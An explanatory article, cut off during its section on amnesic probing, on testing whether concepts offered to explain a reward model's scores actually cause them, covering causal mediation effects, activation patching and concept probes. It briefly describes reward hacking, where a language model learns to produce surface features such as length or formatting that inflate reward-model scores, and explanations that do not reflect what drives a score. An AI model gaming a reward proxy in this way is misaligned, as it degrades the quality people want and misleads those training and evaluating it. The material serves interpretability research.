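# Do a reward model's stated concepts cause its scores? Mediation tests and their limits

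## Reward models and the concepts said to explain their scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response, usually one written by a large language model, and returns a single number as a proxy for human preference. Developers use this score to train language models, pick the best of several answers and filter data. The score comes without an explanation, so a growing number of methods add one in human terms, for example that the response was helpful, accurate or too wordy. A *stated concept* is a human-readable quality offered as a reason for the score. It may be a *mediator*, meaning a variable through which a change in the response changes the score, or it may only accompany the score, as when "accurate" and a high score occur together for some other reason.

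### Learning from pairs

Reward models learn from comparisons, which people tend to make more easily and reliably than they assign absolute marks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual data: for each prompt there are two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The ranking comes from people or from an automated source, such as another language model's judgement. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952, then turns two scores into a probability:

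P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change the probabilities or the training loss. A score of −3 is therefore neither good nor bad on its own, and explaining it means explaining why it is higher or lower than the score of some other response.

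*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) includes a pair of answers that makes a convenient running example. The prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. One answer is long, opens with "Sure!", bolds phrases, and attributes the reds and purples to an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short and plain, and correctly explains that the plant stops producing chlorophyll as daylight decreases and other pigments become visible. FsfairX, an openly available reward model with about seven billion parameters, scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the true one at −3.0468. The false answer leads by 0.0156, and σ(0.0156) is about 0.504.

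The two scores are nearly tied. To the digits printed, both are multiples of 1/64, as they would be in the 16-bit number format bfloat16, which allows no smaller gap between scores of this size. The pair is therefore an illustration, and only weak evidence of a strong preference for formatting. The order still matters because some training methods keep the order and discard the margin. Suppose, as an addition to the published example, that the reward model comes with an explanation, which describes the false answer as "accurate". That description is wrong, but a judgement of accuracy may still have produced the higher score, and whether it did is much harder to settle.

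### What people do with the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score is often combined with other signals. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the training signal includes a "general reward" from a small Skywork reward model, along with rewards for factuality and penalties for bad formatting and excessive length. Best-of-N sampling uses the score without any training. The language model writes N answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reward models also label data. Shinoda and colleagues scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preferred and dispreferred pair for training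 a language model. If the two answers about autumn leaves had been the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in such a set, the false one would have been labeled as preferred.

The other main use of reward models is evaluation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats both reward models and automated judges as stand-ins for human preference. It warns that when these stand-ins overvalue surface features, they distort conclusions in evaluation and invite *reward hacking* in training, where a language model learns to produce the features, such as length, instead of the quality people want.

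The standard check on a reward model is a benchmark, which counts the model's correct choices. Malik and colleagues built one with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing yields 25%. The top model in their table in mid-2025 reached 84.6% on factuality. Models that choose on quite different grounds could get the same score. For example, a reward model that relied on length alone would pass every item in which the accurate response was the longest.

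### From the text to the number

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the usual recipe: take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a linear map from the last hidden state to one number. That map is the linear reward head:

r = w·h + b

The vector h is the model's internal state at the final token (a token is a word or piece of a word), w is a vector of learned weights of the same length as h, and b is a constant. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, uses this form. It starts the head from random weights and continues training the backbone along with it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. What the model computes about a response therefore affects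 the score only if it reaches h.

Subtracting one response's score from another's cancels the constant b, leaving r₁ − r₂ = w·(h₁ − h₂). The result depends only on how the two states differ along the direction w. A difference perpendicular to w has no effect on the score, however much information it contains.

The numbers in h are *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces as the long lists of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the activations at each token accumulate in the *residual stream*, a term Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and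 the outputs of all earlier layers.

Because h is a sum and the head is linear, the score is also a sum. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, splits the score into one term for the embedding, one for each attention sublayer, one for each feed-forward sublayer, and the constant b. A model with 32 layers therefore has 65 terms besides b. The sum is exact once the final normalisation step is absorbed into w. A sublayer's term shows how much that sublayer added to this score, but the effect of removing the sublayer also depends on how the outputs of later layers change.

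Layers and individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would name, which is the reason for *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a very long list of features. In the version that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use, the steps are

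z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre)) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

where W_enc, W_dec and b_pre are learned, TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ. They made the list 16 times as long as h and set K to 3/64 of its length. For a model whose h has 4,096 entries, that means 65,536 features with at most 192 active at once.

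If the autoencoder works on the same h that enters the head, each active feature adds zᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score, where zᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its column of W_dec. Whatever the reconstruction misses is left over as error. The features have no names, so a person or, more often, another language model reads texts in which a feature is active and proposes a description. Researchers still value the technique in 2026, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

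### Three forms of a stated concept

The explanation "accurate" could reach the user in several ways, and what a test has to intervene on differs from one to the next.

The stated concept could be an *attribute score*. Some reward models first rate a response separately on qualities such as helpfulness or verbosity, then combine the ratings into one number with a weighted sum. They learn to produce these ratings from data that people have rated on each quality. ArmoRM, one of the two reward models that Nadaf examines, produces 19 such ratings and weights them differently for different prompts. For the false answer about leaves, the stated concept would be a high accuracy rating.

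The concept could instead be a *named direction or feature* inside the model. Researchers find a direction by comparing activations on texts that show a quality with activations on texts that lack it. Nadaf did this for confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness, then measured the angle between each direction and w. In an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the cosine was 0.323 for verbosity and 0.290 for helpfulness. By this measure, verbosity is about as good a candidate as helpfulness for explaining the model's scores.

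Features from a sparse autoencoder come with the same kind of labels. Zhang and colleagues build a reward model whose head works directly on these features. They report a weight of +0.000801 for one described as covering calculations and programming. *SparseRM* (2025) does something similar for truthfulness. Four of its ten most prominent features concern whether statements are correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another has a label about concluding or summarizing statements, which is closer to form.

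The remaining possibility is text written before the score, either a rubric listing what a good answer needs or a rationale arguing for a verdict. The first judging principle in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) makes factual accuracy "the gatekeeper" and warns against rewarding "elaborate detail or confident tone that masks errors". A judge that followed this principle and noticed that the autumn hormone was invented would have ranked the short answer first. But a judge can also write "accurate" and then base its score on something else.

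### Rival causal stories

At least three accounts fit the observation that the false answer received the higher score and the explanation "accurate".

*Accuracy drives the score.* The reward model forms an internal estimate of how accurate the response is, and that estimate raises the score. In this case, the estimate is wrong. An explanation that calls the response "accurate" is therefore wrong about the response but right about what raised the score. This is easy to overlook because the natural reaction to a false answer marked "accurate" is to dismiss the explanation altogether.

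An answer's length and formatting can raise both the accuracy reading and, by a separate route, the score. The two are then correlated across thousands of responses even though neither affects the other. Human ratings show at least the link between length and perceived accuracy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 participants. Of the twelve text features they measured, length had the strongest association with how factual people found a response (a standardized coefficient of 0.09), while the density of numbers and names, their proxy for factual content, had almost none (0.01). The analysis is correlational, and longer answers may really contain more facts. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposed that an assertive tone similarly influences human judgements of truth. An accuracy attribute trained on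 ratings like these can inherit their dependence on length.

Some explanations come after the score is fixed, when another system looks at the response and supplies a plausible reason. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasons. GPT-4o was given pairs of responses that a reward model had already ranked and was asked to name the behaviours behind the ranking. A reason passed if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raised its score and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring response lowered its score. On FsfairX, the reward model in the leaves example, 35.6% of GPT-4o's reasons passed both tests, and on two other reward models the figures were 35.0% and 38.1%. An explainer trained on the outcomes of such tests reached 48.4% on FsfairX. Some failures may come from clumsy rewriting of the responses, so the failure rates don't show exactly how often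 the explanations were false. Still, a fluent reason supplied after the fact is clearly weak evidence about the score.

The stories make different predictions about what would happen if someone could change one thing and leave the rest alone.

| Story | Change only the accuracy reading or explanation | Change only the length, with the accuracy reading held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drives the score | Score changes | Score stays the same |
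| Length drives both | Score stays the same | Score changes |
| Explanation comes afterwards | Score stays the same | Depends on what really drives the score |

Mixed cases are possible and probably common. Length might raise the accuracy reading, which in turn raises the score. The reading would then be a mediator, but "accuracy" might not be the right name for it. Accuracy might also carry part of the effect and length the rest. In that case it is more useful to estimate how much each contributes, which is what direct and indirect effects are defined to measure.

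### The model's reasons and people's reasons

Discussions of reward models often confuse what causes a model's score with what caused the human preferences it learned from. The two can differ. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate answer, and in their data the more accurate answer is usually also the better formatted one. Accuracy caused every label, but a reward model trained on those labels could still reach a low loss by tracking formatting, which is easier to detect.

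A model can learn a feature that did not cause people's votes, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *What's In My Human Feedback?*, their study of seven preference datasets. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, responses with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher after adjusting for length, but the researchers cannot be sure that the formatting caused the votes. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating their list of features with a range of text embeddings and settings, so the list is somewhat fragile.

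Bharadwaj and colleagues measured this gap by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and comparing reward models' choices with people's. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being the preferred answer was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for the human judges. The training data favoured jargon only slightly, with annotators choosing the more technical answer in 54.4% of the cases where the two answers differed. Yet the reward models went against the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. The human sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three judgements per pair, and the judges were not the annotators who had labelled the training data. Even so, an account of what people value would have been a poor guide to what raised these models' scores.

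Testing whether a stated concept mediates a score is in one respect easier for a reward model than for a human annotator. Researchers can run the model on the same prompt any number of times, with a sentence deleted or an activation overwritten, and get a new score each time. They can't erase an annotator's memory of the first reading before asking for a second judgment with the bold text removed.

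## Total, direct and indirect effects

*Causal mediation analysis* is the branch of statistics that divides an effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that bypasses it. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study people, whom they can usually observe under only one treatment. The same definitions apply to a reward model, but researchers can also observe it under combinations of treatment and mediator values that no study of people could produce.

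### From path coefficients to counterfactuals

For most of the twentieth century, mediation analysis relied on linear equations. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, trace this approach from the geneticist Sewall Wright to the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny in the 1980s. With T for the treatment, M for the mediator and R for the outcome, the usual equations are

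M = αT + error and R = βT + γM + error

A one-unit change in T then has a direct effect of β and an indirect effect of αγ, and the two add up to the total effect. This arithmetic fails if T and M *interact*, meaning the effect of M on R depends on T.

Researchers usually estimated a direct effect by adjusting for the mediator, but *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that this can give a biased answer. It also showed that a trial in which each participant receives both treatments, in random order, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) then defined both effects in a way that works for any equations, linear or not.

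Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied these definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. They describe their work as a first attempt of this kind. Other researchers had already overwritten activations in 2017 and 2018, but Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit the 2020 work with making the causal approach popular.

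### A worked example

Take the short, correct answer about autumn leaves, and a rewritten version that adds padding and bold text but keeps the same facts. Let T = 0 stand for the original and T = 1 for the rewrite. M is the model's internal accuracy reading and R is the score. The numbers here are invented: the reading is 1 for the original and 3 for the rewrite, and the score is

R = T + 2M + TM

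The rewrite adds one point by itself. Each unit of the accuracy reading adds two points for the original answer and three for the rewritten one, and that extra point per unit is the interaction.

M(1) is the reading that the model would produce for the rewrite, so M(0) = 1 and M(1) = 3. R(t, m) is the score for version t when someone sets the reading to m. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x by intervention, as opposed to observing that X equals x. In a log of existing responses, long answers may mostly come from prompts that call for detail, so comparing them with short answers would mix the effect of length with the effect of the prompt. Rewriting one answer to a fixed prompt avoids this because it carries out do(T = 1).

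The formula gives four scores:

| | Accuracy reading 1 | Accuracy reading 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer (T = 0) | 2 | 6 |
| Rewritten answer (T = 1) | 4 | 10 |

Ordinary runs of the model produce only the 2 and the 10. The other two scores require someone to overwrite the reading.

The *total effect* is the whole change in score when the rewrite replaces the original and everything else follows:

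R(1, M(1)) − R(0, M(0)) = 10 − 2 = 8

The *controlled direct effect* is the change in score when the reading stays at one chosen value m:

R(1, m) − R(0, m) = (1 + 3m) − 2m = 1 + m

The controlled direct effect is 2 at a reading of 1 and 4 at a reading of 3. With an interaction, this effect varies with the reading m, so a researcher who reports it has to say which value of m was used.

The *natural direct effect* keeps the reading at the value it had under the original answer:

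R(1, M(0)) − R(0, M(0)) = 4 − 2 = 2

For one pair of answers, this natural direct effect is the controlled direct effect at m = 1. Over many pairs the two effects differ, because each original answer has its own reading. Pearl compares the natural direct effect to the test in employment discrimination cases, where a court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

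The *natural indirect effect* comes from moving only the reading. Pearl keeps the original answer and gives it the reading that the rewrite would have received:

R(0, M(1)) − R(0, M(0)) = 6 − 2 = 4

The indirect effect has no controlled version. A researcher can block the route through the reading by holding the reading fixed, but, as Pearl points out, the direct route contains no variable that could be held fixed to block it.

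### Why the indirect effect is 4 or 6

The natural direct effect of 2 and the natural indirect effect of 4 add up to 6, two points short of the total. Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017), in *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators*, define the natural indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which amounts to moving the reading while keeping the rewritten answer:

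R(1, M(1)) − R(1, M(0)) = 10 − 4 = 6

Both numbers are correct. The 4 is what a higher accuracy reading would have added to the original answer's score. The 6 is what the rewritten answer's score would have lost if its reading had stayed low. The two-point difference appears only when the answer is rewritten and the reading also rises. Daniel and colleagues call this the mediated interaction, and they consider the choice of where to count it somewhat arbitrary in many applications. Counting it as direct also gives a valid split, with a direct effect of 10 − 4 = 6 and an indirect effect of 4.

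The *proportion mediated*, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, has the same ambiguity. It is 6/8, or 75%, with the rewritten answer as the reference, and 4/8, or 50%, with the original. The statement "accuracy explains 75% of the effect" therefore needs a note on which answer the researchers held fixed. The percentage is also misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. If the direct effect is −3 and the indirect effect is +4, the total is 1 and the proportion mediated is 400%. The proportion is also unreliable when the total effect is small. The two published answers about leaves had nearly tied scores, so a proportion calculated from that pair would mostly reflect rounding.

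The ambiguity is as large as possible in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin without treatment also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, even though the total effect is recovery. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, use the same structure with smoking as the treatment and blood pressure as the mediator. The effect of smoking more on heart disease is then entirely indirect, through blood pressure, while the effect of smoking less is entirely direct. They call this a paradox but accept that natural effects are legitimate causal quantities.

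Their remedy, for treatments that vary continuously, such as the length of an answer, divides the change into infinitesimal steps, splits each step into a direct and an indirect part, and adds up the parts. The two effects always sum to the total, and reversing the change reverses only their signs. If the accuracy reading in the worked example rises in a straight line as the rewrite is phased in, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect 5. But the split depends on the path, and the two finished answers do not determine which path is right. If the reading rises slowly at first and faster later, as M = 1 + 2t² for a rewrite that is a fraction t complete, the direct effect is 2⅔ and the indirect effect 5⅓.

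### Running the model again

The score R(1, M(0)) combines two conditions that cannot occur together, the rewritten answer and the reading that the original would have received. In Pearl's drug example, this corresponds to a treated patient who takes as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. The investigator can learn that amount only by leaving the patient untreated, and can rarely test the same person under both conditions. Vansteelandt and Daniel call such quantities *cross-world counterfactuals* and note that even experiments give no information about them, so researchers studying people have to make assumptions that no data can check.

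Researchers can produce the combination directly in a network. They run the model on the original answer and record the reading of 1. They then run it on the rewritten answer and overwrite the reading with that 1, a step called activation patching, which gives the score of 4. Swapping the two answers' roles gives the score of 6. Because the researchers set both the answer and the reading, they don't need the assumptions about confounding that analyzing recorded data would require.

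Vig and colleagues used this procedure to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models that predict the next word and are not reward models. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", they divided the probability that the next word was "he" by the probability that it was "she". A smaller ratio meant that the model followed the stereotype more strongly. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio from about 0.14 to 13.1. The total effect, which is the change divided by the starting ratio, was about 92.6. They then left "nurse" in place and gave chosen neurons the values they would have had for "man". The resulting change in the ratio was those neurons' natural indirect effect.

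The mediator has to be a specific set of numbers that researchers can overwrite. This is simple for an attribute score, but "the accuracy reading" inside a model may be spread over many activations, and the result depends on which ones they include. If they replace the whole final state h that enters the reward head, the score must change by the full total effect, so they learn nothing about accuracy.

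The two responses also have to line up token by token. Vig and colleagues swapped one word for another and used only professions that are a single token, so each activation had an obvious counterpart. A padded answer has more tokens than the original, so if the original has thirty, the activation at the padded answer's fortieth token has no natural counterpart. Combining the rewritten answer with activations from the original may also put the network in a state that no real text would produce.

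Researchers often replace a component's value with zero, an average over many inputs, or its old value plus noise. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of their survey, warn that this choice strongly affects which components appear influential. Only the value from the paired response gives the natural indirect effect as Pearl defines it. The sign of the effect also varies between papers. The survey's formula subtracts the score after the intervention from the score before it, which would turn the 4 in the worked example into −4.

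### Drawing the mediator from a distribution

Some mediators have no single natural value. A judge that writes a rationale before its score may write a different one each time, so M(0) is a whole range of texts. *Interventional effects* suit this case. Let G(t) be a random draw from the distribution of M(t) among cases that share the same background characteristics. In Vansteelandt and Daniel's version, the interventional indirect effect is

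E[R(1, G(1))] − E[R(1, G(0))]

where E is an average over cases and draws. To estimate it, researchers would show the judge the rewritten answer along with a rationale drawn from those it writes for rewritten answers, then repeat this with one drawn from those it writes for originals, and compare the average scores. In the worked example there is only one value to draw on each side, so the result is again 6.

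Interventional effects are attractive in human studies because they need weaker assumptions than natural effects do and correspond to policies that someone could carry out. Vansteelandt and Daniel give the example of changing how much a population smokes, which a health authority could do without knowing how much each person would have smoked under a different genotype.

A random draw, however, breaks the link between each case and its own mediator value. Suppose half the prompts are history questions, where the rewrite raises the accuracy reading from 1 to 3 but the reading has no effect on the score. The other half are mathematics problems, where each unit of the reading adds two points to the score but the rewrite leaves the reading at 1. The natural indirect effect through accuracy is then zero for every prompt. With draws from the pooled prompts, however, the rewrite raises the average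 reading by 1 and each unit adds one point on average, so the interventional indirect effect is 1. Drawing separately for history and mathematics brings it back to zero.

### What each effect says about a stated concept

If a reward model comes with the explanation "accurate", each effect corresponds to a different question about it.

| Effect | Worked example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | Does the rewrite change the score at all? |
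| Natural indirect | 4 or 6 | Does the accuracy reading carry the effect? |
| Natural direct | 2 | Does anything bypass the accuracy reading? |
| Controlled direct | 1 + m | What would the rewrite do to the score if accuracy were held equal at m? |
| Interventional indirect | 6 | How much would the average score change if readings shifted to what rewritten answers receive? |

The natural direct effect is zero if only accuracy affects the score, and the indirect effect is zero if the accuracy reading changes alongside the score without affecting it. In the worked example, neither effect is zero. Accuracy accounts for either most or half of the effect, and the score still changes by two points when the accuracy reading is held fixed.

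"Direct" means only that the effect avoids the mediator under study. The two direct points might pass through a verbosity reading that nobody measured.

The controlled direct effect is the most useful of these for someone who wants to change the model. Robins and Greenland showed that a trial that randomizes both the exposure and an intervention on the mediator can estimate how much of the harm controlling the mediator would prevent, even when an interaction makes direct and indirect effects inseparable. The equivalent here is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. Holding every answer's accuracy reading at 1 would remove 8 − 2 = 6 points of the rewrite's advantage, while holding it at 3 would remove 4.

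### Several concepts at once

Most explanations name more than one concept, and adding up the effects from separate tests of each concept can overstate or understate their combined effect. In the table below, a rewrite raises two concepts, A and B, from 0 to 1, and the indirect effects use the original response as the reference.

| How the score works | Effect through A | Effect through B | Sum | Total effect |
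|---|---|---|---|---|
| A raises B, and only B affects the score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The score rises only if both are high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The score rises if either is high | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A raises the score and B lowers it | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When A raises B, both concepts lie on the same route, so the sum counts that route's effect twice. When the score depends on both concepts being present, testing each one separately detects neither effect. In the last row, the effects add up correctly but cancel out, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that nothing had happened. In Pearl's medical example of opposing effects, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk of thrombosis.

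With two mediators, the first of which may affect the second, an effect can take four routes: through neither, through each alone, or through both in turn. Daniel and colleagues find eight versions of the effect along each route, depending on how the other three routes are set, and 24 ways to choose one version per route so that the four add up to the total effect. They consider comparing all 24 feasible, but the same exercise for three mediators impractical.

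Vansteelandt and Daniel avoid much of this by drawing mediator values at random. For each mediator in turn, they shift its distribution while drawing the other independently. The method works even if nobody knows which mediator affects which. If length influences the accuracy reading, any effect that runs from length through accuracy to the score counts towards the indirect effect through accuracy. A remainder term captures any change in how the two mediators vary together, so the parts still sum to the total effect.

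Their example of smoking in pregnancy shows why the remainder can matter. Tobacco smoke before birth affects asthma and wheezing only in children with a particular genotype. A programme that reduced smoking only among mothers of children without that genotype would have no effect through smoking, but the smoking term alone would not be zero, and the remainder corrects for this.

In a network, the causal order is often clear from the architecture. An earlier layer can affect a later one but not the reverse, and attribute scores that the model computes in parallel from the same final state cannot affect one another. If the reward is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that depend only on the prompt, their separate effects add up exactly to the total effect.

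Deeper inside a model, the indirect effects of separate components may not add up to their joint effect. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did for attention heads on a test of pronoun resolution, where the sum differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%. The gap was much larger for neurons on the profession prompts. In the small model, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while overwriting all of them together had an effect of 112.3. In the largest model, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2.

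Part of that gap comes from measuring the effects as ratios. If two neurons each triple the ratio, their separate effects are 2 (3 − 1), but their joint effect is 8 (9 − 1). Reward scores are less affected by this problem because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of preference, so factors that multiply the odds add to the score. Interactions inside the network can still make the separate effects predict the joint effect poorly.

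### When the average is zero

Researchers usually report effects as averages over many prompts, and the average can be zero even when the concept affects every score. Suppose a rewrite makes every answer sound more confident, raising a confidence reading by 2. Each unit of confidence adds two points to the score on trivia questions and subtracts two points on medical questions. The natural indirect effect is then +4 for every trivia question and −4 for every medical one, so with equal numbers of each, the average is zero. The effects can also cancel if confidence always raises the score but the rewrite raises the reading for half the answers and lowers it for the rest.

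Studies of people can rarely detect such a pattern within individuals. With a reward model, researchers can calculate the effect for each pair and examine the whole distribution, or average the sizes of the effects without their signs, which gives 4 here. Random disturbances also push unsigned averages above zero, so they need a comparison, such as the average change from overwriting an unrelated part of the model in the same way. Separate averages for different kinds of prompt are easier to interpret, if the researchers guess the right division. In the small GPT-2 model, Vig and colleagues' average total effect of 112.3 combined an average of 129.4 for professions stereotyped as female with one of 15.2 for those stereotyped as male.

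## What a concept probe shows

To measure an indirect effect, researchers must overwrite a mediator, but they don't know in advance which activations to overwrite for a concept such as accuracy. They usually find candidates by training a *probe*, a small model that predicts a concept from another model's activations. A successful probe shows that the concept is *decodable*, but not that it affects the score.

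### Fitting a probe and a direction

To probe a reward model for accuracy, a researcher collects answers that people have marked as accurate or inaccurate. The researcher runs the reward model on each answer, leaving its weights fixed, and saves the activation vector h from one layer and one token, often the last. The next step is to fit a linear map from the saved vectors to the labels. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the standard form, which for one concept is

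ŷ = g(p·h + b)

Here p is a vector of learned weights, b is a constant, and g turns the sum into a probability. For a numerical concept such as length, g leaves the sum unchanged. Fitting the probe means choosing the p and b that minimize the prediction error on the labeled answers. The probe's direction is p scaled to unit length.

Subtracting averages gives another kind of *concept direction*:

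u = (average h over accurate answers) − (average h over inaccurate answers)

The two directions can differ a lot. Suppose one activation equals accuracy plus some noise, and a second activation equals that noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers accuracy exactly, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). The noise averages out of u, so u lies along the first activation alone. The second activation gets a large probe weight even though it contains no information about accuracy by itself.

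Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on answers that the researcher did not use to fit the probe. Accuracy on the fitting data means little, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit a few thousand random labels perfectly. Held-out accuracy shows whether the pattern holds for new answers of the same kind. It also needs a baseline, because a probe that always predicts the most common label is 90% accurate if 90% of the answers have that label.

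### Control tasks

A probe can still reach high held-out accuracy by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Because the same words recur in the test data, a probe could learn each word's usual label. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which is possible only by memorizing. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

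A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy on parts of speech only to 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points, because the extra units had mostly served to memorize the random labels.

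The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Probes were compared by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model. For an accuracy probe on a reward model, a similar control would shuffle the labels among answers of the same length.

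### From "decodable" to "used"

The argument that a reward model uses accuracy because a probe can decode it has five steps:

1. The probe predicts accuracy labels on new answers better than a suitable baseline.
2. The activations therefore contain information about the labels that a linear map can extract.
3. This information concerns accuracy itself, and not something that usually accompanies it, such as length.
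4. Later parts of the reward model use the information, so changing it would change the score.
5. They use it along the direction p that the probe found.

Held-out tests and control tasks support the claim that the activations contain the information. Separating accuracy from length requires data in which the two do not always vary together. Probing cannsupport the last two steps, because the researcher never changes an activation and checks the score.

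A network with two activations is enough to show the failure. Let a be +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one, and let l be +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The final state and the score are

h = (a, l) and r = 0·a + 2·l

A probe with weights (1, 0) decodes accuracy perfectly, but overwriting a, the coordinate that encodes accuracy, doesn't change the score. If half the answers are accurate, and 90% of the accurate answers are long and 90% of the inaccurate ones are short, then accurate answers score 1.6 on average and inaccurate ones −1.6. The correlation between accuracy and score is 0.8. Together, the perfect probe and the strong correlation would be persuasive evidence that accuracy affects the score, even though it has no weight in it.

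The opposite mistake is also possible. Take the earlier example in which the activations are accuracy plus noise, a + n, and the noise n alone, and let the score be their sum:

h = (a + n, n) and r = a + 2n

Changing an answer from inaccurate to accurate raises this score by 2. But moving the activations along the probe's direction, (1, −1), doesn't change the score, because that direction is perpendicular to the reward head, (1, 1).

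| Network | True effect of accuracy on the score | Reward head times probe direction | Reward head times difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stored, length scored | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Accuracy mixed with shared noise | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The difference of averages is right in the second network but wrong in the first, where it picks up length because accurate answers tend to be long. Comparing a concept direction with the reward head can therefore produce both false alarms and false reassurance. Pushing the activations along u in the first network would also raise the score, so an intervention doesn't settle whether a direction represents the concept it is named after.

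Trained networks can store information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Probes still decoded tense from the models' sentence vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was almost the same for models trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses.

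Much of the information came from word vectors the models inherited from earlier training. In a related experiment on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors lowered the tense probes' results to between 60% and 63%. A reward model usually inherits far more, since it starts as a complete language model. A probe may well find accuracy, tense or politeness in it simply because these concepts helped predict text.

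### Removing what the probe finds

*Amnesic probing* was an early attempt to test directly whether a model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear probe for a property to the final activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a text. They deleted the probe's directions from those activations and repeated the process until no linear probe beat guessing by more than a point. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts the word. If BERT relied on the property at that point, its predictions should get worse.

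Deleting any directions can damage the model's predictions, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

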